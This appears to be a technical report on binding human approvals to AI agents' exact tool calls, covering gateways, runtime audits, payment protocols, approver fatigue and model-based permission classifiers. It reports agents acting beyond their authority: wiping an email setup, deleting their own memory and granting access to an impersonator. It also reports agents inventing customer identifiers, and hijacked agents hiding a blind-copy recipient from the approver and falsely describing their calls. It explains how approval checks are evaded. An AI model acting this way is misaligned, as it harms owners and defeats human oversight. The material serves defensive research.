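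In one case, someone other than the owner asked an agent to delete an email that contained a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting single emails and eventually proposed resetting its whole email setup. It asked the requester to confirm twice, following the good practice of seeking confirmation before a destructive action, but never asked the owner. The requester agreed both times, and the agent wiped the setup, which the owner had to reinstall by hand. The email was still in the mailbox on the provider's server.

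*Approve What, Exactly?* describes two more cases from the same study. In one, a researcher adopted the owner's display name and opened a private conversation with the agent. The agent deleted its own memory and configuration files and gave the researcher administrative access. In the other, two agents rightly distrusted a suspicious email but tried to verify it by asking the owner's chat account, which might have been compromised.

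Shapira and colleagues report that the agents carried out most requests from people who weren't their owners but refused those that looked openly suspicious, such as one for their configuration files. One agent handed over a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to the person asking. This suggests that the agents responded much more to how harmful a request looked than to whether the requester had the right to make it.

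The researchers aimed only to show that such failures can happen, not how often, and they tested early software with very loose permissions. Still, the remedy doesn't depend on the failure rate. The host should identify people by a fixed account number, because anyone can change a display name. It should send each approval request to the person with authority over the affected data, through a channel that person registered beforehand, and ignore answers from anywhere else.

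A login prompt would have stopped the email reset only if something other than the agent had enforced it. The agent could change its own files through the shell, so no separate service could require a login first. Step-up authentication protects a customer database on another machine, but not a folder the agent fully controls.

### Confirming a customer's identity

A customer-service agent has to authenticate someone other than its operator. Suppose the office firm lets customers change their delivery address through an agent. The agent's tool server uses the firm's credential, which can change any customer's record, so a valid credential doesn't show that the person in the chat is the customer whose address would change. The firm could tell the agent in its prompt to check the customer's identity first.

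*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested how well two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, follow such rules. The tests used 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which a simulated customer asks for changes to bookings or orders. An agent broke the rules if it changed a record before checking the customer's identity, carried out an irreversible transaction without the customer's explicit agreement, or used an identifier it had made up.

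The researchers compared agents that called tools directly with agents that had a checker. The checker was the same model in a separate role, and it approved or refused each proposed action before the action ran. After a refusal, the agent could revise its proposal. In one version, the checker also received the company's written rules. The researchers ran every task three times, producing 2,970 conversations. The table compares agents without a checker with those whose checker had the written rules. "Safely" means without breaking any rule.

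| Model and tasks | Completed, no checker | Completed, with checker | Completed safely, no checker | Completed safely, with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

The checker hardly affected how many tasks the agents completed. The largest loss was 3.4 percentage points, which is within the variation between runs. The "tax" in the title is mostly computation, because agents with a checker used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. The safety gain was also small. In the best result from any set-up, GLM-4-9B completed 5.3% of the airline tasks safely, using a checker that didn't have the written rules.

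This is surprising at first, because the checker could block up to 94% of the proposals that broke a rule. One explanation is that the agents seldom found a permitted way to continue, which Sah and colleagues estimate they failed to do after nearly 85% of interventions. In one successful exchange, an agent tried to change a flight without checking who was asking, the checker refused, and the agent asked for the customer's details and finished the task.

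The other explanation is invented identifiers, which appeared in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail conversations. In one of them, the customer hesitated to share personal details, so the agent looked up a made-up name and postcode. The simulated shop returned an account, and the agent treated the customer as verified. A checker had little chance of preventing this, because its instructions were to approve every tool that searches for a customer. An agent can't verify anyone without a search, but this instruction left the most common violation unchecked.

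The checker also failed open. If it refused three proposals in a row, the system ran the last one anyway so the conversation could continue. This happened in only 28 conversations, and the researchers' recalculation showed that if the system had stopped at that point instead, one fewer task would have been completed.

Sah and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may recover better from a refusal, and the low completion rates show that these tasks were hard for the two models they tested. To catch invented identifiers without depending on the model, the researchers propose that ordinary code compare every identifier in a call with the earlier results of the conversation and reject any that doesn't appear there. For the first search, the code would also have to accept details that the customer typed.

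That check establishes where a name came from but doesn't identify the person who typed it. A relative or former colleague may well know a customer's name and postcode. The firm should instead have customers sign in on its website before they chat, and the website, rather than the model, should tell the tool server whose record is open. If the token covers only that record, an invented identifier can't open another one. Before changing a delivery address, the tool server can require the customer to log in again through the same six steps as an employee. If someone can't sign in, the agent can transfer them to a member of staff.

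## Tying an approval to the exact action that runs

A fresh login shows who is present but not what they agreed to. When the office firm's employee approves a deletion, they approve a description on a screen, while the tool server runs a structured call. The description may omit or misstate part of the call, and the call can also change between approval and execution.

In *Loopjacking*, Kumar (2026) reproduced both faults in released agent software. In two products, an approver approved a mock transfer of 20 units to a known vendor, and the software then transferred 2,000 units somewhere else. In a third, the approval prompt displayed only a fragment of the shell command that ran. The remedy is effect binding, which makes an approval valid only for the exact arguments the tool will run with.

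### Dynamic linking in European payments

Banks had to solve this problem before agents existed. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires "dynamic linking" when a customer authenticates to make a remote payment. The bank must tell the customer the amount and payee, and the resulting authentication code must work only for that amount and payee. The bank must also protect the displayed information from tampering and accept each code only once.

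An ordinary one-time code lacks this link.

The rule covers only two values, which is enough for a bank transfer. An email has recipients, a subject, a body and attachments, and a change to any of them can do harm, so an approval for an agent's call has to cover every argument. How the screen identifies each value also matters. The European Banking Authority notes that the regulation doesn't specify how to identify the payee, and gives the account number as one possibility. If a screen shows only a name while the code covers an account number, the user can't tell apart two payees with the same name.

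### Seven requirements for an approval

*Approve What, Exactly?* applies this idea to agents and sets seven requirements:

1. The agent can't read, forge, answer or reuse the approval, or alter how the request looks.
2. The call that runs is the one the user's device signed for.
3. The approval expires and allows at most one execution.
4. Trusted code draws the request from the call itself, and two different calls never look the same.
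5. An outsider who has the user's public key can verify that the user's device approved that call.
6. A standing permission allows only calls that match what the user approved, apart from fields that it explicitly leaves open within a limit.
7. The agent can't win approval by asking over and over.

Meeting the second requirement doesn't guarantee the fourth, because a device can sign an approval for exactly the right call even when the user has read a false description of it.

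### The reference gateway

To test these requirements, the researchers built a gateway called ASU (Agent Step-Up). It runs on a separate machine and holds the credentials for mail, payments and other services, so the agent can't act on them directly. A call that needs approval goes through these steps:

1. **Request.** The agent sends the call to the gateway and may add an explanation in its own words.
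2. **Canonical form.** The gateway rewrites the call in a single standard form. It sorts the fields, makes file paths absolute, converts email addresses to lower case and records the type of each argument. It rejects any argument that the tool hasn't declared.
3. **Hash.** The gateway computes a hash of the canonical call, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the call changes. It stores the call and gives the agent only an approval number.
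4. **Card.** The user opens the gateway's approval page on their phone. The page shows a card that the gateway has drawn from the stored call.
5. **Signature.** If the user agrees, a passkey on the phone signs a challenge that contains the hash.
6. **Single use.** The agent sends the approval number back. The gateway checks that the approval is valid and marks it as used, in one operation that no second request can interrupt.
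7. **Execution.** The gateway runs the call it stored in step 3. If the agent has sent arguments again and their hash differs, the gateway refuses and nothing runs.

The canonical form is necessary because the same call can be written in several ways. Without it, two messages that list the recipient and subject in a different order would have different hashes despite having the same effect, and the gateway would reject an approved call over a harmless difference.

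In outline, the hash and the challenge are:

```
h = SHA-256( canonical(call) )
c = SHA-256( canonical{ label, h, approval number, nonce, g } )
```

SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any text into a 256-bit number, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same result. The label identifies the protocol and its version. The nonce is a random value that the gateway uses only once, and `g` is the hash of a standing permission, or empty if the user grants none. The fields keep their names inside the canonical object so that different values don't produce the same text. If the gateway only joined the values, approval number 12 with nonce 3 would give the same text as approval number 1 with nonce 23, and one signature would be valid for both.

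The card follows strict layout rules because an agent can hide things inside an argument. The gateway makes invisible characters visible, shortens long values and warns that it has done so, and lists every recipient, account, web address and file path in the title. Argument names chosen by the agent appear in a separate part of the card so they can't be mistaken for the gateway's own labels. The agent's explanation appears in a collapsed box marked as untrusted.

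The approval process takes little computing time. On a laptop, the gateway took 3.5 milliseconds to answer a call that needed approval and 3.4 milliseconds to verify a signature, not counting network delays or the user's reading time.

The signature also serves as a receipt. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), an individual draft submitted to the IETF, proposes a portable format for these receipts so that another organisation could verify them without trusting the agent's operator. A receipt proves that someone's key signed the approval for a call, but not that the call ran only once. To ensure that, the gateway or the receiving service has to keep its own record of used approvals.

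### An email with an extra recipient

In one test, a user asks the agent to email a weekly report to their boss. An attacker has taken control of the agent, so it adds a blind copy to an outside address. The agent's description of the email omits the copy but is otherwise accurate.

If the approval request consists of the agent's description, the user sees the right file, subject and recipient, and has no reason to refuse. The gateway instead builds its card from the call. The card's title includes both addresses, a warning line shows that there are two recipients, and the list of arguments includes the blind copy. The researchers showed both versions to 15 language models acting as approvers, and all of them approved the description but refused the card.

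The agent could try again by requesting approval for an email without the blind copy and adding it afterwards. The changed arguments would not match the hash the phone signed, so the gateway would reject them. This check works even if the approver isn't paying attention, whereas the card prevents the first attempt only if the approver reads it.

### Binding in ten agent runtimes

*Approve What, Exactly?* also audits ten agent runtimes, the software that runs an agent's model and tools. Two runtimes have two approval mechanisms each, so the results have 12 rows. The researchers could measure binding in eight of those rows.

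A mechanism passes if no one other than the approver can change the approved call, either when resuming the paused run or by editing its saved state. It gets a partial mark if someone else can change the call by editing the saved state but not when resuming the run, and it fails if the person who resumes the run can change the call. Deliberate edits by the approver don't count against it.

| Mechanism | Binding | What happens to the approved call | Approval after a restore |
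|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Pass | The SDK rejects a resumed run with different arguments | Works again |
| AutoGen's code approval | Pass | AutoGen runs exactly the code that the approver saw | Asks again |
| MCP Python SDK | Pass | The arguments stay on the tool server | Not applicable |
| Google ADK | Partial | Someone who can edit stored sessions can change it | Works again |
| LangGraph | Fail | Someone who holds the conversation thread can change it | Works again |
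| Agno | Fail | Someone who can continue the run can change it | Works again |
| Pydantic AI | Fail | Whoever supplies the message history can change it | Works again |
| CrewAI's pre-call hook | Fail (low severity) | A later hook can change it | Asks again |

The last column concerns approvals that become valid again. Suppose the firm's agent pauses before an $80 payment and the employee approves it. The runtime records the approval in the run's saved state, makes the payment, and then records that the approval has been used. If someone later restores a copy of the state from just before the payment, the approval is unused again, and resuming the run pays another $80. This can happen by accident, because restoring a saved state is a normal response to a crash.

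This happened in all five runtimes marked "Works again". Their approvals have no nonce or expiry time of their own, so nothing outside the saved state shows that an approval has been used. The fix is to record used approvals somewhere a restore doesn't affect, such as the gateway or the payment service.

MCP passed because the arguments can't change during the pause, but the user's answer doesn't refer to those arguments. In another test, a tool server used exactly the same message to ask for confirmation of a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another. Both payments ran after the user accepted.

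The audit and Kumar agree on most of the products they both cover. Both found that the OpenAI SDK rejects changed arguments. Kumar reproduced the fault in seven Agno releases up to 3.0.9, and the audit found it again in 3.1.3, although that version no longer runs an approved call twice if it is simply repeated. Kumar found that the attack worked on LangGraph only where the access policy let someone other than the approver edit the pending call. The audit still counts LangGraph as a failure because it assumes that the person resuming the run may be hostile.

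The three failures had different causes. Agno checked whether the run still had an approval pending but did not compare the new arguments with those the administrator had seen. In LangGraph, the replacement call kept the original's identifier, so a check of the identifier alone would have passed. OpenClaw displayed only part of a command although it had the full text, and its next release compared the displayed command with the full one and refused to run it if they differed. Comparing the complete call with the approved one immediately before running it would have prevented all three failures.

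These results cover the approval functions that the runtimes document. A careful developer can add the missing checks. The audit did not include Claude Code, Codex or Cursor.

### What binding and the card each prevent

The researchers then ran 27,108 scripted trials with simulated approvers. Four of the attacks took place after approval: changing the arguments, reusing an approval that had already been used up, extending a standing permission to a new recipient, and redirecting an approved file path. Each of these attacks succeeded every time when the approval covered only a run or session, but none succeeded against the gateway.

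False descriptions are a separate problem. The researchers tested them with 609 pairs of ordinary and injected tasks from AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark. The agent claimed to be doing the user's task while requesting the injected action. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded against two simulated approvers. One compares the request with the user's task, and the other believes the agent's text whenever it is on screen.

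| What the approver sees | Approver compares | Approver believes the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's description | 54% | 54% |
| The agent's description, with a one-time code | 54% | 54% |
| Payee and amount only | 5% | 18% |
| Full card with the agent's explanation | 3% | 54% |
| Full card without the explanation | 3% | 5% |

For the comparing approver, the card cut successful attacks from 54% to 3%. The remaining attacks used actions that the policy allowed without asking for approval, such as fetching a web page. The 3% is a best case because this approver checks the whole card against the gateway's own rendering of the correct call, which makes it better than any person.

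The card did not protect an approver who believed the agent's explanation, which is a good argument for leaving the explanation out. Without it, a user may find an unusual request harder to understand, but they can still ask the agent about it in the chat.

The short display, which shows only the payee and amount, did well here, but it lets more attacks through than the full card when the agent describes its actions truthfully. With a simulated approver that sometimes overlooks differences, 20% of attacks succeeded against the short display and 6% against the full card. An injected email can differ from the requested one in its body or an extra recipient, and the short display shows neither.

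With the simulated approvers, the gateway still completed all 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks and asked for approval about three times for every four tasks.

### Language models as approvers

Some products already send approval requests to a model, as Claude Code does with its classifier. The researchers therefore tested 15 models from nine vendors on 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests, some of which looked suspicious. Each model made its decisions from the agent's description, from the full card, and from the card without the explanation.

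The models caught 30% of the attacks from the description and 98% from the card. Every model did better with the card, and the weakest went from 13% to 90%. No model caught more than 52% from the description. The models never caught a hidden recipient from the description because it didn't mention one. They caught 96% of look-alike web addresses from the description because the agent's text repeated the suspicious address.

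The hardest cases for the card were fully visible, plausible substitutions, such as an account number with two digits swapped. The models caught 88% of those. They did just as well with the explanation on the card as without it, unlike the simulated approver that believed the agent.

The models refused no harmless requests when they saw only the description, but they refused 16% when they saw the card. Most of these refusals came from the test's design. To avoid using real documents, the researchers had filled message bodies with placeholders, which the card displayed. Of 103 refusals, 88 cited the placeholder, often on the grounds that the agent was not sending the real report. Without those cases, the rate would have been about 2%. The placeholders don't explain the high catch rate for attacks, which would still be 92% if every refusal that mentioned a placeholder counted as a miss.

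With the card, Gemini 4 Argon caught every attack without refusing any harmless requests, whereas GPT-6 Luna Pro caught every attack but refused 39% of the harmless requests. The set of 34 requests is small and the researchers wrote it, so the results are better evidence for the difference between the two displays than for a ranking of models.

### Assumptions behind the formal proof

Tests can only try particular attacks. The researchers therefore also modelled the gateway in Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols against an attacker who controls every message, over any number of sessions. In this model, the agent is the attacker. Tamarin proved that a call runs only if the user approved that call, given three assumptions:

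- The user decides from the trusted parts of the card, not from the agent's explanation.
- Only the person who holds the device can register a user's first passkey.
- The approval page is honest, meaning that it shows the card that belongs to the challenge it asks the phone to sign.

When the researchers removed any one assumption, Tamarin found an attack. Without the first assumption, the agent describes a payment of 5 to an acquaintance while requesting one of 500 to an attacker, and the user approves the request. The signature is valid and covers the payment of 500. In a dispute, the receipt would show that the user's device approved that payment, although the user never understood what they were approving.

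The gateway enforces the second assumption by requiring a one-time registration token, which the user receives through a channel the agent doesn't control. It can't use cryptography to enforce the first, or the third, since the phone doesn't display what it signs. The proof that an approval works only once doesn't depend on any of the three assumptions.

### What the gateway didn't improve

Showing the card on a separate phone added no measurable protection over showing the same card on the agent's own machine. The results matched in 137 of 140 scripted comparisons and in all of the AgentDojo ones. The other three scripted comparisons differed because only the gateway offered standing permissions. The experiments didn't include an attacker who controlled the machine's display, which is the case where a phone would help most.

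Repeated requests remained a serious weakness. Without limits, an agent that kept asking always succeeded against the simulated approver that overlooks some differences. The gateway allows one pending request per session, merges identical requests and locks the agent out after three refusals, but the attack still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time. In the audit, none of the seven mechanisms the researchers could test limited repeated requests at all, so even this partial protection would be an improvement.

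Approval also does not stop calls that never trigger it. A series of small payments always succeeded when the policy had no limit on the total, and never succeeded when it had one.

Asking for approval of every action may not solve the problem either. In a simulation where each prompt made the next careless approval more likely, 35% of attacks succeeded when the gateway asked about every action, and 31% when it asked only about amounts and new payees. Which policy did better depended on the assumed rate of fatigue. None of the experiments involved people, so they don't show how often a real employee would notice the blind copy.

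### Standing permissions

Approving every call separately is tedious when the calls are alike. Under European payment rules, a customer must authenticate fully to add a payee to a list of trusted beneficiaries or to set up a series of equal payments to one payee. The bank may then let those payments through without asking again. The same rules exempt payments of up to €30, but only until they total €100 or there have been five in a row, depending on which limit the bank uses.

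The gateway offers something similar through an "allow similar" box on the card. The gateway itself writes the permission from the call the user has just approved, and the user's signature covers that permission. Every argument keeps its approved value unless the permission explicitly lets it change. An amount can vary up to a cap and a message up to a set length, but recipients, accounts, file paths and web addresses always stay fixed. The permission applies to one tool in one session, with an expiry time, a maximum number of uses and a maximum total.

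Permission to send weekly status emails to the manager doesn't let the agent send anything to a customer. It does let the agent send the manager different text each week, which is safe only if the manager is allowed to see anything the agent might include.

Whether these permissions help depends on who grants them. In the test where an agent tried to extend a permission to a new recipient, the permissions reduced successful attacks from 20% to zero for the approver who sometimes overlooks differences. They raised successful attacks from 30% to 70% for an approver who often approves without reading, because one careless click also approved later calls.

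### Microsoft's ADR 0030

Microsoft's open-source Agent Governance Toolkit binds approvals in much the same way. The design is in ADR 0030, an architecture decision record (a short document that explains one design choice). The record's status has been "accepted" since June 2026, which means the project has implemented the design, according to Microsoft's *Architecture Decision Records*.

Under ADR 0030, the toolkit hashes the whole action, identifies each approver, gives the approval an expiry time and checks the approval again just before execution. An approval works once, and the toolkit refuses the action if it can't complete any of the checks. A language model's output doesn't count as a human approval.

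*Approve What, Exactly?* reports that attempts to change the arguments after approval or add a hidden recipient failed in its tests. It calls the toolkit's design the strongest outside design tested, but identifies one flaw in the canonical form. The toolkit writes decimal numbers the way Python does, so a program in another language would compute a different hash for three of five sample numbers. The mismatch causes a refusal, not a wrong execution, and storing money as whole cents avoids it.

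The application, not the toolkit, draws the approval card, so a developer could still show users the agent's own description. The application must also limit the number of requests, because the toolkit doesn't. The researchers opened 50 pending requests without being blocked.

### Google's AP2

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) covers only purchases but involves several companies that don't have to trust the agent or one another. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses signed documents called mandates. The shop uses a Checkout Mandate to see what the agent may buy, and the payment companies use a Payment Mandate to see what it may pay.

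Suppose the office firm's agent orders a printer while the employee is present:

1. The agent fills a basket, and the shop signs a statement of its contents and price.
2. The agent prepares both mandates. Each contains a hash of the shop's signed statement.
3. A screen called the Trusted Surface shows the mandates to the employee and obtains a signature if they agree. The protocol forbids any language model in this part.
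4. The company that holds the firm's payment details verifies the Payment Mandate and releases a credential for the payment.
5. The shop verifies that the Checkout Mandate matches what it signed, then completes the sale.

Because both mandates contain the same hash, nobody can use the payment approval for a different basket. UCP, a commerce protocol that works with AP2, also requires the data to be in a canonical form and the buyer's signature to cover the shop's signature.

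If the employee won't be there, they sign open mandates instead. These set limits, such as a price range or a list of shops, and name the agent's key. The agent later signs the final mandates with that key, and the shop and payment companies check them against the limits. An open mandate is a standing permission, and AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task.

Under the specification, an agent may not present another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one, so that it can't approve several purchases with one permission. But AP2 treats an agent as a potential attacker, and an attacker wouldn't follow this rule, so the companies that receive the mandates have to enforce it. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) requires those companies to reject any final mandate they have already processed. Reusing an open mandate is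 acceptable only if its terms allow it and all the totals stay within their limits.

*Approve What, Exactly?* tested AP2's limits by trying to cancel out amounts, disguise payees and stretch permissions, and the limits held. Two weaknesses lay outside the signed mandates. Google's sample approval card shows a payee name that the merchant chooses, while the mandate covers the payee's identifier, so two payees can look the same. A budget for several purchases also works only if the developer stores and adds up the earlier ones. Otherwise, two payments that each fit the budget can together exceed it.

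| | Reference gateway | ADR 0030 | AP2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an approval covers | Every argument of one call, or a limited set of similar calls | One complete action | One purchase, or limits on later purchases |
| Signature over the approved action | User's passkey | None from the approver | User's key, or that of a trusted provider |
| What draws the request | Gateway | The developer's application | Trusted Surface |
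| Main weakness in the tests | Repeated requests | No limit on requests | Ambiguous payee names; budgets that depend on the developer |

### When the approved call is itself wrong

Binding guarantees that the approved call runs, but the approved call can still be a bad one. Aviv and colleagues identify 48 threats to AP2, eight of which they rate as high-risk in at least one kind of deployment. Many of them involve influencing the agent before anyone signs. If a product page contains a planted instruction that makes the agent choose an overpriced printer, the mandates will correctly describe that printer and every signature will be valid. If the employee is present, they may notice the price. Otherwise, only the limits in the open mandates can stop the purchase.

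*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a gate that checks where each value in a tool call came from before the call runs. For example, a file name from an error log that a stranger may have written can be used as a file path once trusted code has validated it. But the log can't determine which tool is called, mark the call as approved or cause a second attempt. The gate also requires separate permissions for the content of a change and for running the call, each valid for only one exact action.

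In 400 coding tasks, Santos-Grueiro observed no unauthorised field, effect or execution, and the agents completed 231 of the tasks safely. A developer has to classify every field of every tool and write the validators, which is a lot of work for a firm with many tools. The gate therefore suits the few tools that can do serious damage, and it would work alongside a signed approval.

An approved call can also become wrong while it waits. Suppose the employee approves the deletion of record 4172 when it has no open orders, and a customer places an order a minute later. The arguments and the hash haven't changed, but the employee might now refuse. Course slides from UT Austin recommend storing the facts that the approver relied on and checking them again just before the call runs. In the slides' example, an approval for a quiz expires after 15 minutes and becomes invalid if a student has already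 attempted the quiz. The firm's delete tool could store the number of open orders with the approval and require a new approval if the number has changed.

### Testing an approval step

An approval check protects only the interfaces that call it. TYPO3's *ADR-132* (2026), a decision record from a web-publishing project, describes an agent feature that checked a digest of the reviewed action in one interface but not in another. The feature also continued when it failed to record an approval, so a destructive call could run with no record of who had approved it. Putting the digest check and the recording requirement in the function that every interface uses prevents such gaps, just as a shared download function does for web address checks.

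Kumar recommends testing the final effect instead of the status message. The office firm could do this with a test record and a mail account that nobody uses:

- Approve a deletion and confirm that exactly that record disappears.
- Refuse a deletion and confirm that nothing changes.
- Approve a call, change one argument before it runs, and confirm that the system refuses or asks again.
- Submit a call with an extra recipient and confirm that the approval request shows it.
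- Present a used approval and an expired one, and confirm that both fail.

The firm should repeat the third test through every interface that can edit or resume a paused task. It should also restore a state saved before an approved call and resume the task to check whether the call runs twice, as it would in five of the runtimes in the audit.

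## How well people and models judge approval requests

Binding ensures that the call an employee approves is the call that runs, but not that the employee reads the request. An employee who approves every request stops no harmful calls. This habit forms easily when requests are frequent and few are harmful.

### Prompts per harmful call

Suppose the office firm's agents make 1,000 tool calls a day, of which 5 would do harm. A gate holds all 5 and also asks about 20% of the harmless calls:

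1. Harmless calls: 1,000 − 5 = 995
2. Prompts about harmless calls: 995 × 0.20 = 199
3. All prompts: 199 + 5 = 204
4. Prompts per harmful call: 204 ÷ 5 = 40.8

An employee who judges every prompt correctly answers about 41 prompts for each harmful call they stop. At 15 seconds each, the day's 204 prompts take 51 minutes. An employee who approves everything without reading is right 97.5% of the time (199 out of 204) and may not find out about the five harmful calls until much later.

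Nearly all of the prompts the employee reviews are false alarms. If the gate asked about only 2% of harmless calls, the employee would see about 25 prompts a day, or 5 for each harmful call. A host that prompts for every tool not marked safe increases the number of prompts.

### What an approval rate leaves out

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic gave a newer figure of 97% and took it as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex.

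The figure alone can't establish that. In the example above, a perfect reviewer would approve 97.5% of prompts, and Anthropic acknowledges that most real prompts are probably for safe commands. Measuring the quality of review requires knowing how many requests should have been refused and how many of those requests users refused. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they evidently read some requests. But a user may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so this rate is weak evidence of how well users spot danger.

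Users' settings are better evidence that people tire of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules cover an interpreter such as Python, which can run almost anything. Anthropic also found that 62% of users had either told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command or used the mode that skips prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode.

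Sandboxing reduces permission prompts by letting commands run freely within fixed limits. In Anthropic's internal use, it cut them by 84%. The same cut would reduce the firm's 204 daily prompts to about 33, or about 7 per harmful call if all five harmful calls still triggered prompts. That assumption is optimistic, because some harmful commands would run inside the sandbox without a prompt and could still damage the project's own files. Anthropic's figure also doesn't measure whether people judged the remaining prompts any better.

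### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic tested people's judgment more directly before it made auto mode the default. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran.

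Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode, in which a classifier judges the call, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). It blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed 6 that testers had refused. Requiring approval from both would therefore have stopped 943 commands, just 6 more than the classifier alone.

At the testers' rate, the firm's employee would catch 0.68 of the 5 harmful calls each day, or one for every 300 prompts on average. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of that decline may be because people who click quickly are more likely to reach 50 prompts. At 5%, the employee would catch one harmful call for every 816 prompts.

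The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so developers with a real database might be more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it was arguing for its new default. Still, the testers refused clearly dangerous commands so rarely that it is unsafe to assume people review a command when prompted to approve it.

A firm can run a similar test on its own staff by occasionally inserting a plainly wrong request about a dummy record and counting the refusals. This would be much more informative than an approval rate, which organisations can calculate by exporting permission decisions from Claude Code, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

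### Noticing that an agent has gone wrong

In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people recruited online worked with agents that the researchers had sabotaged. Each person did three of nine tasks, such as choosing the best job candidate when a hidden note in one CV skewed the agent's ranking. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed anything unusual, and the researchers counted "unsure" as noticing.

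With a single disclaimer at the start, 8.6% of people noticed the problem. The share was 20.0% with a reminder beside every reply and 25.0% with an alert that interrupted the work when the agent's output was suspicious. The paper gives two conflicting sets of group sizes, so the exact differences are uncertain, but most people missed the problem even with the interrupting alert.

The alert helped most when the output was easy to check. Detection rose from 6.3% to 40% for a cover letter but only from 7.9% to 15% for a travel plan. Some participants who missed the attack said the warnings made them trust the system more. Participants did not approve individual tool calls, so the study is evidence about attention to an agent's work rather than about approval prompts.

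A clearer account of the agent's work doesn't necessarily help either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, the Microsoft prototype described earlier, each involving 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants used the agent to compare the prices of annual passes and daily tickets for an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had guessed a child's price it couldn't find, and only three participants noticed.

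The second study compared three kinds of summary of finished tasks. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text that linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the kinds of summary, which may explain part of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable.

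In the third study, the researchers built the list of requirements and assumptions into a new display and compared it with the original. Participants found errors faster with the new display, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271, but they judged only slightly more answers correctly, 37 of 48 instead of 35. The published averages imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. Their confidence in these wrong judgments was higher with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6.

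*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found a similar mismatch among 36 people overseeing agents: their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, while their success at finding defects varied widely. They ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the specific evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect.

Akhawe and Felt's 2013 field study of browser warnings, *Alice in Warningland*, is a standard reference for the finding that a warning's effectiveness depends strongly on its design. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites it alongside older research showing that people accept familiar-looking consent dialogs out of habit. Low detection rates are therefore a reason to redesign an approval prompt or show it less often, but they don't prove that people can't review anything.

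### A model in place of the person

Claude Code's auto mode hands most approvals to a classifier. A call goes through these steps:

1. Claude Code applies the user's permission rules. It sets aside very broad allow rules, such as one for any Python program, because they would let most dangerous commands skip the classifier.
2. Tools that only read, and edits to files inside the project, run without further review.
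3. For any other call, the classifier gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
4. If the quick check flags the call, the classifier examines it again and reasons through the decision.
5. If it still objects, the agent receives the reason and can try something safer.

Qwen Code's *Auto Mode* documents similar rules for that coding agent. The agent also sets aside broad allow rules and still sends any call that matches an "ask" rule to a person.

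Claude Code's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't influence the classifier to approve a bad call, and removes tool results because they may contain planted instructions. Without them, the classifier often can't determine where a value came from. If the agent cancels job 123, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up that number or made it up.

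Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls from its own staff, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. The quick check alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5%. The full classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history. Anthropic says auto mode shouldn't replace careful human review of critical systems.

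If these rates held for the firm's 1,000 calls, the classifier would block about 4 harmless calls a day and stop about 4 of the 5 harmful ones. That is roughly one false alarm for each harmful call stopped, compared with 40 for the gate in the example. This is only a rough estimate because it combines rates from different sets of calls. False alarms are also less disruptive here, since the agent usually finds another way without interrupting anyone.

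Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

### Requests that don't state their limits

Error rates are much higher when the user's request leaves its limits unclear. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents 128 maintenance tasks with deliberately ambiguous instructions. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The benchmark's answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but the agent tried to delete a colleague's, and the permission checker approved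 the deletion.

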